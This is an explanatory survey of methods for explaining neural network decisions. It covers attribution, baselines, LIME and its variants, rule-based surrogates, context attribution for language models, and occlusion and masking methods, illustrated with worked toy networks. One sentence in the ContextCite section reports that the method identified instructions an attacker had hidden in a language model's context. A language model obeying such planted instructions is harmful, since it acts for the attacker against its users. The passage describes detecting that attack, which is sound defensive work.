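# Explaining neural network decisions: sampling, perturbation, propagation and interpretable architectures

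## What does it mean to explain a neural network's decision?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a list of blood values, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the multipliers, known as weights, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Anyone with the finished network can read every weight, but this helps very little. Molnar points out in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, far too many for a person to follow. Explaining a decision means giving an account of it that is true of the network and that a person can follow. The account usually identifies which parts of the input raised or lowered the score for an answer, and by how much.

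People want explanations partly because a network can reach the right answer for a bad reason. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the winning entry in PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition contest, which recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Many of the contest's horse photographs carried the mark, and the organisers had overlooked it for years. Samek and Müller also cite a network with a thousand categories that had never learned to distinguish dumbbells from the arms lifting them. Test scores do not reveal such faults, because the test photographs contain the same accidental patterns as the training photographs, but an explanation can sometimes reveal them from a single image.

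### The network as a function

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) treats the trained network as a decision function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd), the features, and returns one number, the score for one possible answer. The features might be pixel brightnesses or clinical measurements. For a yes-or-no question, the decision depends on whether the score passes a threshold. When there are many possible answers, each has its own function, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score.

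This raw score is the logit. Networks that choose among answers usually convert their logits into probabilities as a last step, and a logit and its probability can need different explanations. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes a small network in which some features add the same amount to every answer's logit, which changes all the logits but none of the probabilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, follows a common convention and explains the logit.

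A network consists of layers, each feeding the next. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The bend at zero makes the function nonlinear. Without some nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

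About the smallest network worth explaining has two inputs and one ReLU unit, with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of -1:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)

For the input (2, 1), the sum inside is 2 + 1 - 1 = 2, so the output is 2. For the input (0, 0), the sum is -1, so the output is 0.

The gradient of f is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. At (2, 1) both slopes are 1, so raising either input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. At (0, 0) both slopes are 0, because a small change to either input leaves the sum below zero. Standard software computes gradients automatically, even for very large networks.

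### What an explanation consists of

A global explanation describes how a network behaves in general. For example, one can search for the image that maximizes the network's score for "car" and inspect it. Samek and colleagues note that such a prototype is of little use to someone puzzled by one borderline case. That person needs a local explanation, which states what counted for and against the network's answer for that input. The kind of explanation needed also depends on who is asking. Samek and Müller suggest that a patient may want to know that a blood sugar reading was too high, while a regulator may care more about patterns across many patients.

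Explanations also differ in whether they are added after training or built into the network's design. A post-hoc explanation starts from a network trained without regard to explaining it. An interpretable architecture constrains the network from the start so that its own computation yields the explanation. According to Molnar, one advantage of interpretable models is that their explanations of their predictions are often faithful. Post-hoc methods that treat the model as a closed box are flexible, since one can replace the model or the method without changing the other. The line between interpretable models and post-hoc explanation is blurry, because even logistic regression, a textbook interpretable model, needs some arithmetic on its coefficients before anyone can read them as odds.

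A local post-hoc explanation is usually an attribution, which is a list of numbers φ1, ..., φd that measure how much each of the d features contributed to the decision. An attribution drawn over an image or a text is called a heatmap. Contributions are measured against a baseline, the value or input that stands for "feature absent", such as zero, a blur or an average. A mask specifies which features keep their real values and which take the baseline's. Masking a word in a sentence usually means replacing it with a neutral placeholder.

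Many methods aim for completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output. With x' for the baseline:

φ1 + ... + φd = f(x) - f(x')

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so it does not make an attribution correct. For the small network at (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the pair (100, -98) is absurd, but it is complete because it sums to 2, the change in the network's output from the baseline.

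Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They consider a judge who receives a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. A persuasive but wrong explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences follow from it.

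Researchers have no record of a network's true reasons to check an explanation against, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, mask random parts of a text, use the explanation to predict the language model's score, and compare the prediction with the real score. This comparison gives 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. Other proxies rest on different assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their conclusions can vary with the task and the model, and how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem.

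### Why a linear model explains itself

A linear model is a weighted sum, f(x) = w1x1 + ... + wdxd + b. Relative to a baseline x', feature i contributes wi(xi - x'i), which is simply its weight times its value when the baseline is zero. The contributions add up exactly to f(x) - f(x'). If the small network had no ReLU and no bias, it would be x1 + x2, and its output at (2, 1) would be 3. Against a baseline of zero, the first input would contribute 2 and the second 1. This split would be uncontroversial because each slope is the same everywhere and no feature alters the effect of another.

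Samek and colleagues extend the same arithmetic to gently curved functions by multiplying each feature's slope by its difference from a nearby reference input whose score is zero. A feature therefore gets credit only if its value differs from the reference and the output responds to it. They apply this method to a two-layer network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one weak sample, little cement and a below-average age lowered the prediction, while a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offset this.

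### Why a deep network does not

Features in a deep network interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the others. Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress", which a language model scores as positive. Masking "never" turns the score negative. Methods that assign one number to each word credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although neither is a positive word. The positive sentiment comes from the two words together, and separate scores for each word cannot represent that.

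*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of explanation on four datasets covering film reviews, two kinds of question answering, and captioned images. Explanations that included combinations of features reconstructed the models' outputs about 20% more faithfully than a linear fit with one number per feature. The linear fit also levelled off as more masked inputs were supplied, while the fit with combinations kept improving. Part of the linear fit's shortfall therefore comes from the format of the explanation, and more computing will not remove it. Listing every combination is impractical, since 20 features already have more than a million subsets. *ProxySPEX* can avoid doing so because only a small share of the combinations matters much.

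Any explanation based on slopes can also change abruptly when the output barely does. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(0, x - 100), whose slope is 0 at x = 99.99 and 1 at x = 100.01, although its output is almost the same at both points. The slope jumps because the function bends at x = 100, and a deep ReLU network contains a great many such bends.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how a network's slope behaves as the bends accumulate. They built networks that had 200 ReLU units in each layer and took a single number as input, then recorded the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one point gave almost no information about the slope at the next. They also proved that, for typical inputs, the correlation between slopes halves with every layer. Skip connections,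 which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, greatly slow this decay. For a 100-layer network with skip connections and suitable rescaling, the analysis predicts a correlation of 0.7.

These results describe networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to shrink during training, but it does not disappear. When Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16, a trained image classifier, successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) confirms that noise is still a standard complaint about plain gradient maps.

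Each input's contribution also depends on the baseline, the reference input used for comparison. In a linear model, changing the baseline shifts the contributions predictably, but when inputs interact, it can change which inputs get the credit. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x1 times x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the two inputs share the credit equally. With (1, 0), the second input gets all of it, because the first has not changed. Both answers are correct for the baseline used.

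A baseline of zeros can be a bad choice, even though it often seems the natural one. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) discusses pressure recordings of the oesophagus, in which disease can show up as missing pressure. A baseline of zeros then resembles the disease itself, so the attribution vanishes where it should be largest. Blurred images and random noise are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the network's gradients there may be unreliable. Geiger and colleagues instead generate a healthy version of the same patient's recording and use that as the baseline, which gave more faithful attributions on three medical datasets. This approach suits medicine, where "healthy" has a meaning, but it is much less clear what the equivalent baseline would be for a photograph of a dog.

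A search for a baseline may settle on a picture that looks identical to the original but has a completely different score, as Samek and colleagues warn. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions at which to make a tiny change, and these changes add up. General rules have not settled the choice of baseline either, according to *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025). In practice, a variable can look important merely because its value lies far from the baseline, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out. Readers therefore need to know which baseline produced an attribution map before they can interpret it.

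### How should an output of 2 be divided?

The difficulty arises even in the small network, which has one bend, two inputs and an agreed baseline of (0, 0). Its output is 2 at (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires the two attributions to add up to 2. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The total is too high by 1 because it leaves out the bias of -1, and someone has to decide how to divide that bias between the inputs.

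The network's values at the points in between do not settle the question:

| Inputs present | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Second only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 2 |

The second input produces no output by itself, but adding it to the first doubles the output to 2. One could argue for splitting the credit evenly, because the weights are equal and neither input reaches 2 without the other, or for giving the first input more, because it is larger and produces some output alone. How much more depends on a rule that the function does not contain. Each family of methods uses its own rule, and these rules produce different splits.

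### What each family requires

The families also differ in how much access to the network they require. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. White-box access also includes weights, internal values and gradients, and grey-box access covers the many levels in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares the network to a car, which an auditor with black-box access can crash-test and an auditor with the weights can also inspect part by part.

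| Family | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Fit a simple model (a local surrogate) to the network's outputs around one input | Answers to queries |
| Perturbation, including Shapley values | Replace features with the baseline and record the change in output | Answers to queries |
| Gradient methods | Compute slopes at the input, or average them over many inputs | Gradients |
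| Propagation | Pass the output score back from layer to layer | Every layer's weights and internal values |
| Interpretable architecture | Build the network so that its computation is the explanation | Control over training |

A method that needs only queries works on any network in the table, as long as each query returns a score. Commercial language models do not always return one. Their usual substitute for a logit is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user of Google's forum reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return them either. An outsider must then construct a score another way,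 for instance by sending the same question many times and counting the answers.

Gradients and layers are even harder for outsiders to access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the specialists whom AI companies invite to test their models for dangerous capabilities can often only query them. The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and examine internally. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group. Outsiders can therefore apply gradient and propagation methods to models fairly close to the frontier, but companies decide whether outsiders can apply them to the closed models that are ahead.

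## How does fitting a simple model to sampled inputs explain a decision?

Sampling methods query the network on many variants of one input and fit a simple model to the outputs. This model, called the local surrogate, serves as the explanation. A simple model can work because it only has to match the network near that input, just as a complicated curve can look almost straight over a short stretch. The best-known sampling method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

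### The steps of LIME

LIME describes an input using features that a person can understand. It describes a text by which words are present, even if the classifier works internally on long lists of numbers. It divides a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. A mask z has one entry per feature, 1 if the feature is kept and 0 if it is removed, so a mask of all ones represents the original input.

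LIME then draws random masks, deletes the chosen words or greys out the chosen patches, and records the network's score for each result. To these scores it fits a linear model g(z) = b + w1z1 + ... + wdzd, with the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(x(z)) - g(z))²

Here x(z) is the input after masking, and the sum runs over all the sampled masks. The weight π(z), known as the kernel, shrinks as the distance D between the original and the masked input grows:

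π(z) = exp(-D(x, x(z))² / σ²)

A small kernel width σ makes the fit depend almost entirely on samples close to the original input, while a large σ weights all samples about equally.

Hundreds of coefficients are too many for a person to interpret, so LIME keeps only a few. It selects features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the model to those features by least squares. The refitted coefficients are the attribution.

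Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. They also tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words LIME should find. It recovered over 90% of them, which is encouraging, but these models are far simpler than a deep network.

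The choice of features limits what LIME can express. If a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. Segmentation can also fail. *LIMEcraft* (2021) found that automatic division into superpixels favours sharp edges and breaks down on noisy images or partly covered objects, which is a particular problem in medicine. LIMEcraft therefore lets the user draw the segments by hand.

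### Three answers for one small network

The network from the previous section, max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) at the input (2, 1), has two inputs and so only four possible masks, which LIME can test in full. With a baseline of zero, the output is 2 when both inputs are kept, 1 when only x1 is kept, 0 when only x2 is kept and 0 when neither is kept.

If all four samples have equal weight, each coefficient is a difference between two averages. The output averages 1.5 when x1 is present and 0 when it is absent, so w1 = 1.5. It averages 1 when x2 is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so w2 = 0.5.

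Now suppose that each removal cuts a sample's weight to a quarter. The weights become 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/16. With x1 present, the output 2 counts four times as much as the output 1, and the average rises to 1.8. The average is 1.6 with x2 present and 0.8 with x2 absent. The coefficients are therefore 1.8 and 0.8. As the kernel narrows further, they approach 2 and 1, which are the drops in output when each input is removed alone.

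| Weighting | w1 | w2 | Intercept b | Share of weighted variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples equal | 1.5 | 0.5 | -0.25 | 91% |
| Each removal cuts the weight to a quarter | 1.8 | 0.8 | -0.64 | 96% |
| Ever narrower | approaches 2 | approaches 1 | approaches -1 | approaches 100% |

All of these fits are correct, but they describe different neighbourhoods of the same input, so the second input's share depends on which neighbourhood the user has in mind. Only the first row is complete, since its coefficients add up to 2. LIME is not designed to guarantee completeness, but a variant called Kernel SHAP uses weights that make the coefficients Shapley values, which are complete.

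### Why two runs can disagree

An image with 50 superpixels has more than a thousand trillion possible masks. LIME samples 1,000 of them by default, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). Each run draws a new sample, so the explanation may change from one run to the next.

*S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same prediction of a breast cancer classifier. Only three features appeared in every explanation, and their order varied. Part of this variation comes from Lasso, which can keep one feature and drop another even when their estimated effects are close. *SAM* (2020) found that image heatmaps also change with the random seed and the number of samples.

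The problem persists in recent tests, though its size depends on the set-up. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) explained 250 predictions of a classifier trained on census records. For each prediction, Burger fitted the surrogate to 1,500 samples from real records near the one being explained. Drawing new samples from the same records changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases.

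Larger samples reduce the randomness, but each sample requires a query to the model, and *BayLIME* (2020) notes that these queries take up most of the running time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image network. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's coefficients come close to their limit once the sample size exceeds a bound that grows as 16 to the power of the number of features. For ten features, that factor alone is about a trillion. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so real runs may need far fewer samples. Users therefore can't use it to choose a practical sample size.

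### What LIME converges to

Unlimited sampling would remove the disagreement between runs, but the explanation would still depend on the settings. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the explanation that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows, for tables of numbers. For this kind of data, LIME divides each feature's range into four boxes with equal shares of the data. A sample's entry for a feature is 1 if its value falls in the same box as the original input's value, and 0 otherwise.

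When the model being explained is itself linear, the limiting coefficients are proportional to its slopes, and features the model doesn't use get zero. However, the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. For the function 10x1 - 10x2, in which both inputs matter equally, a kernel width of 1 produced coefficients of about 11.4 and -4.1, while a width of 0.53 reduced the second coefficient to zero. Each coefficient again compares two averages, one over samples inside the original's box and one over samples outside it, and at a width of 0.53 the two averages of x2 are equal. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the surrogate's error at the explained input does not generally shrink to zero, even for a linear model.

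Later work extended the theory to other models and data. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that the limit contains artifacts that can mislead when the model divides the input space into regions, as decision trees do. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reports a more favorable result for images. If the network is smooth, LIME's coefficients resemble gradients averaged along a path and summed over each superpixel, so LIME comes close to a gradient method without needing access to gradients.

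### Better neighbourhoods

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its prediction changes. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, applied LIME to three widely separated points in a dataset shaped like two interlocking half-moons. The boundary curves differently near each point, but the three lines LIME fitted had similar slopes. LIME samples from the whole range of the data and relies on giving nearby samples more weight to make the result local, which was not enough here.

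Their remedy is to search outward from the input, in growing spheres, until the classifier's decision flips, and then to sample around that spot. On a credit dataset, this raised the surrogate's agreement with the classifier near the input from 0.67 with standard LIME to 0.85. Narrowing LIME's kernel raised it only to 0.70. *ABLE* (2025) also builds its local models around the decision boundary, using pairs of adversarial inputs. These methods differ slightly from LIME in what they explain, since they describe what would flip the decision, which may lie some way from the input.

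Other proposals try to make the samples realistic. Sampling correlated features independently produces odd combinations, such as a tumour with a large radius and a small perimeter. Burger found that 66% of independent samples of these two measurements were atypical of the data, against 12% when the sampler preserved the correlation. On census data, however, sampling produced impossible records about 73% of the time even when it preserved correlations, the same rate as independent sampling. Most of these records had negative capital gains or losses. Drawing from real neighbouring records avoided this.

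Photographs with grey patches are off-distribution inputs too. The 2019 work on generative models replaced the grey with a synthesised background, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) does the same with a newer image-filling network. Blurring the patch or changing its contrast takes less computation. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach and also replaces LIME's distance with one modelled on human vision. The new distance made the explanations of a clean photograph and a distorted copy more alike.

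Deleting words from a sentence leaves broken text, and a short sentence has few distinct masks, or sets of words to delete. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) instead generates whole sentences that lie between the original and sentences with the opposite label. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write one fluent text for each mask and reports gains over standard LIME of 34% to 135% in ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking quality. But these methods add a second, unexplained neural network. Cai and colleagues found that their explanations depended heavily on the generator, and built an alternative that edits real sentences by transparent rules.

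### Rules in place of coefficients

A surrogate can also be an if-then rule instead of a linear model. Anchors, which *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) first described, looks for a rule that is enough to keep the network's answer the same. A rule's precision is the share of sampled inputs satisfying it that receive the same answer as the original input, and its coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies. As *MAnchors* (2025) formulates the method, it returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision with high probability.

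*A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) gives an example from health records. For one patient whom a model predicted would die, the rule was "M Best = 1b". In cancer staging, the M code records spread to distant parts of the body. The rule's precision was 0.96, so the model would predict death for about 96% of sampled patients with this code when their other values vary. Its coverage was 0.22, so it applies to roughly a fifth of cases.

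Suppose that any output above 0.5 from the small network means "yes". The rule "x1 is present" then has precision 1, because when x1 is present the output is 1 without x2 and 2 with it. The rule is correct and easy to remember, but it omits x2, which doubles the output.

LORE, from *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, to produce close neighbours of the input, some with the same answer and some with a different one. It then fits a decision tree to them. The input's path through the tree gives the rule that explains its answer, and paths to a different answer give counterfactual rules, which state what would have to change. Here the counterfactual rule would be "if x1 is absent, the answer is no".

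Rules hold only for the distribution that produced the samples, even though they look more definite than coefficients. They can also contradict one another. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original Anchors experiments on income, reoffending and loan data, and in every case found pairs of anchors that applied to the same input but implied opposite answers.

### Tracing a language model's answer to its sources

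Language models often answer questions from documents placed in their prompt (the context). *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to find which sentences of the context led the model to make a given statement. It removes each sentence with probability one half, records how probable the original statement remains, and repeats this for a few dozen random masks. It converts each probability p to log(p / (1 - p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better, then fits the coefficients with Lasso. It weights all masks equally, as in the first row of the table above.

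In one example, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least as many masks as sentences. Lasso can work with fewer because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the number of masks needed grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter. On three datasets and two language models, ContextCite matched or beat rankings based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. When an attacker had hidden instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

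Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect trouble when several sentences carry the same information. If either of two sentences is enough to produce an answer, removing one alone changes nothing, so a very narrow kernel gives both a score of zero. Weighting all samples equally is more useful because it credits each sentence with half the effect, but no weighted sum can represent the fact that either one is enough. A richer surrogate helps in such cases. Butler and colleagues fit boosted decision trees to the masked outputs and extract combinations from the trees, using a tenth of the queries that the earlier SPEX method required.

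A second weakness is that ContextCite may find no source for a statement that builds on an earlier one. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence of the response. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces such chains backwards through the conversations of AI agents. Applying ContextCite recursively in this way improved every accuracy measure on all four models tested, but each call took 64 passes through the model, compared with one for attention-based scores.

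Neither method guarantees a limit on the error in its scores. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for the narrower task of estimating the effect of removing each token (a word or piece of a word) alone. The number of model evaluations depends on the permitted error, not on the length of the prompt. The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that the joint effects of many removals fade quickly, and the algorithm needs the model's derivatives as well as its outputs. It also shares the problem with duplicates, which both score zero because removing either one alone has no effect.

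### What a close fit establishes

Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend running the masking test of faithfulness described earlier, on masks that the fit did not use, before trusting an attribution. A good result shows that the surrogate predicts the network's output for inputs drawn in the same way, but is weaker evidence about other inputs, including those nearest the original. Burger trained a small neural network on half-moon data and fitted surrogates around 50 points on its boundary. The average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the explained point, because only 4% of the samples fell there. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that for any explanation there is some neighbourhood in which it fits badly, so a claim of good fit means little unless the neighbourhood is specified.

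Different sets of coefficients can also fit almost equally well, so a low error alone is not a reason to prefer one feature ranking over another. In Burger's census experiment, shuffling the sampled features independently of one another changed the top-ranked feature in 20% of cases, but the error on held-out records rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066.

Even if a simple model matches the network on every mask, it doesn't show how the network computes its output. The function x1(1 + x2)/2 gives the outputs 2, 1, 0 and 0 on the four masked inputs, as the small network does, so LIME explains both in the same way. Yet the function multiplies its inputs, while the network adds them and cuts off the result at zero. Both return 4 at (2, 3) and at (4, 1), but at (1, 3) the function returns 2 and the network returns 3.

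## What does removing parts of the input reveal?

Masked inputs can explain a decision without a surrogate. One can remove a single part of the input, run the network again, and take the drop in the score as that part's contribution:

R_i = f(x) - f(x with feature i removed)

Occlusion is the image version of leave-one-out, which removes one part of the input at a time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to test whether a classifier locates an object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball". For a car, the strongest response in one of the network's inner layers came from text on the bodywork,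 but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. A part of an image can therefore produce a strong response inside the network without mattering much to the decision.

The size of the square affects the result. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a gradient-based method, compared occlusion maps made with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Covering some parts of the picture raised the score for "tiger cat", possibly because those parts held evidence for a competing class.

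### Interactions counted twice, or cancelled

For the small network max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) at (2, 1), with a baseline of zero, leave-one-out gives the attributions (2, 1), the same values that LIME approached as its kernel narrowed. These attributions add up to 3, but the output is 2.

The surplus comes from the interaction between x1 and x2. Alone, x1 produces an output of 1 and x2 produces 0, but together they add another 1. Removing x1 lowers the output by 2, because both its own 1 and the shared 1 disappear. Removing x2 lowers the output by the shared 1. The two drops total 2 + 1 = 3, which counts the shared 1 twice. In general, if an effect requires k features to be present together, leave-one-out counts it k times.

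Redundant features cause the opposite error. A second network, 1 - max(0, 1 - x1 - x2), outputs 1 if either input is present and 0 if neither is. At the input (1, 1), both features score zero, as the duplicate sentences did in the previous section, so the explanation accounts for none of the output.

Removal also misses evidence that comes from a concept's absence. *What is Missing?* (2026) examines neurons that respond when a concept is not there. For example, the function max(0, 1 - x1) outputs 1 when x1 = 0, and "removing" x1 by setting it to zero has no effect. The paper proposes explaining the same output on inputs from other classes, where the concept does occur. In the example, the output is 0 when x1 = 1, and removing x1 raises it to 1.

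### Averaging over random masks

Hiding many parts at once brings some of these joint effects into view. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score each pixel by the network's average output over random masks M that keep it:

S_i = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M_i = 1]

Here E denotes an average, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. With N sampled masks, the estimate is

S_i ≈ (1 / (N · E[M_i])) Σ f(x ⊙ M) M_i

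RISE makes each mask by drawing a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the picture and shifting it at random. Switching pixels on and off independently would allow far too many masks, and the resulting speckled pictures can make the score jump. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, another image classifier. In one photograph of sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few black sheep.

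With all four masks equally likely, the small network gives x1 a score of 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, and x2 a score of 1, the average of 0 and 2. In the redundant network both inputs score 1, so neither gets a score of 0. But an input that the network ignored would score 0.75 in either network, the average output over all masks. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores. Subtracting the average output when the feature is hidden solves this. For the small network it gives 1.5 and 0.5, the coefficients that LIME found with equal weights. The next section covers a different average over subsets, the Shapley value, which is also complete.

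### Searching for the smallest mask

One can also search for a single telling mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value m_i between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept). Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that destroys the score:

minimise λ Σ(1 - m_i) + f(x masked by m)

The "preservation game" looks for the smallest part that keeps the score high:

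minimise λ Σ m_i - f(x masked by m)

The constant λ sets how heavily each deleted or kept pixel is penalized. When λ is small, deletion on the small network removes only x1, which is enough to bring the output to zero, and preservation keeps both inputs. On the redundant network, deletion has to remove both inputs, while preservation keeps just one, which can be either. Comparing the two results reveals the redundancy, which leave-one-out does not detect.

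The search uses 300 steps of gradient descent, so it needs access to the network's gradients, which occlusion and RISE do not. It also tends to find patterns that merely disrupt the network's output. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole. Fong and Vedaldi discourage this by learning a coarse mask, penalising abrupt changes in it and shifting it slightly at random during the search.

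Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, found more such artefacts in deletion than in preservation. They suspect that deletion is too easy because, with a thousand classes, it succeeds by raising the probability of any of the 999 others, whereas preservation must support one particular class.

Anyone can check a mask by editing the picture. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask fell on a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Covering each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training pictures for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In a picture of a truck, Fong and Vedaldi blurred the rear bumper, which another method had highlighted, and the score rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

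### Adding regions one at a time

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, build up the important part of a picture greedily. They cut the picture into regions, start from an empty set S, and repeatedly add the region α with the largest gain:

F(S ∪ {α}) - F(S)

The objective F mainly combines two measurements: how closely the network's internal features for the revealed regions match the target class or the original picture, and how far the match falls when those regions are removed from the full picture. Two smaller terms reward confident predictions and discourage regions that resemble each other.

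The second measurement matters when regions affect the output only in combination. At (1, 1), the small network outputs 1 with both inputs and 0 with either alone. Searching only by adding inputs to an empty picture therefore gives no basis for choosing one at the first step, but removing either from the full input reduces the output from 1 to 0.

Greedy selection is guaranteed to come close to the best subset if adding an input never reduces F and raises it by less as the set grows. Networks easily break the second condition. For example, at (2, 1), adding x2 to the empty set leaves F unchanged, but adding it once x1 is present raises F by 1. Chen and colleagues therefore claim no such guarantee and rely on experiments. They also apply the method to examples the network gets wrong, looking for a small region that, when shown alone, makes the network give the right answer.

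The methods differ considerably in cost:

| Method | Network queries for one image | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with d features | d + 1 | Scores |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time | 442 for a picture 224 pixels wide | Scores |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 | Scores |
| Optimised mask | 300 gradient steps | Gradients |
| Greedy ranking of 49 regions | Up to 2,500 | Internal features and probabilities |
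| The same, ranking from both ends | Up to 1,660 | Internal features and probabilities |

### What does "absent" mean?

All these numbers depend on the baseline. If the small network's baseline is (1, 1), for example because both inputs average 1 in the data, leave-one-out gives (1, 0) instead of (2, 1).

Sarpong and Commey separate two meanings of absence. In an intervention, one overwrites the missing features with baseline values, whatever the others are. In the conditional version, one averages the output over inputs that agree with the visible features:

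E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here S is the set of visible features. The two agree in general only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

Replacing part of an image with zeros or an average colour is an intervention that takes little computation. But a constant fill has its own edges and shape. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background can pass for a balloon. A fill that resembles what it covers, on the other hand, removes very little. *Inpainting Insights* tried eight fixed colour rules, including black and several averages, on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and none of the resulting LIME maps ranked the plaster first.

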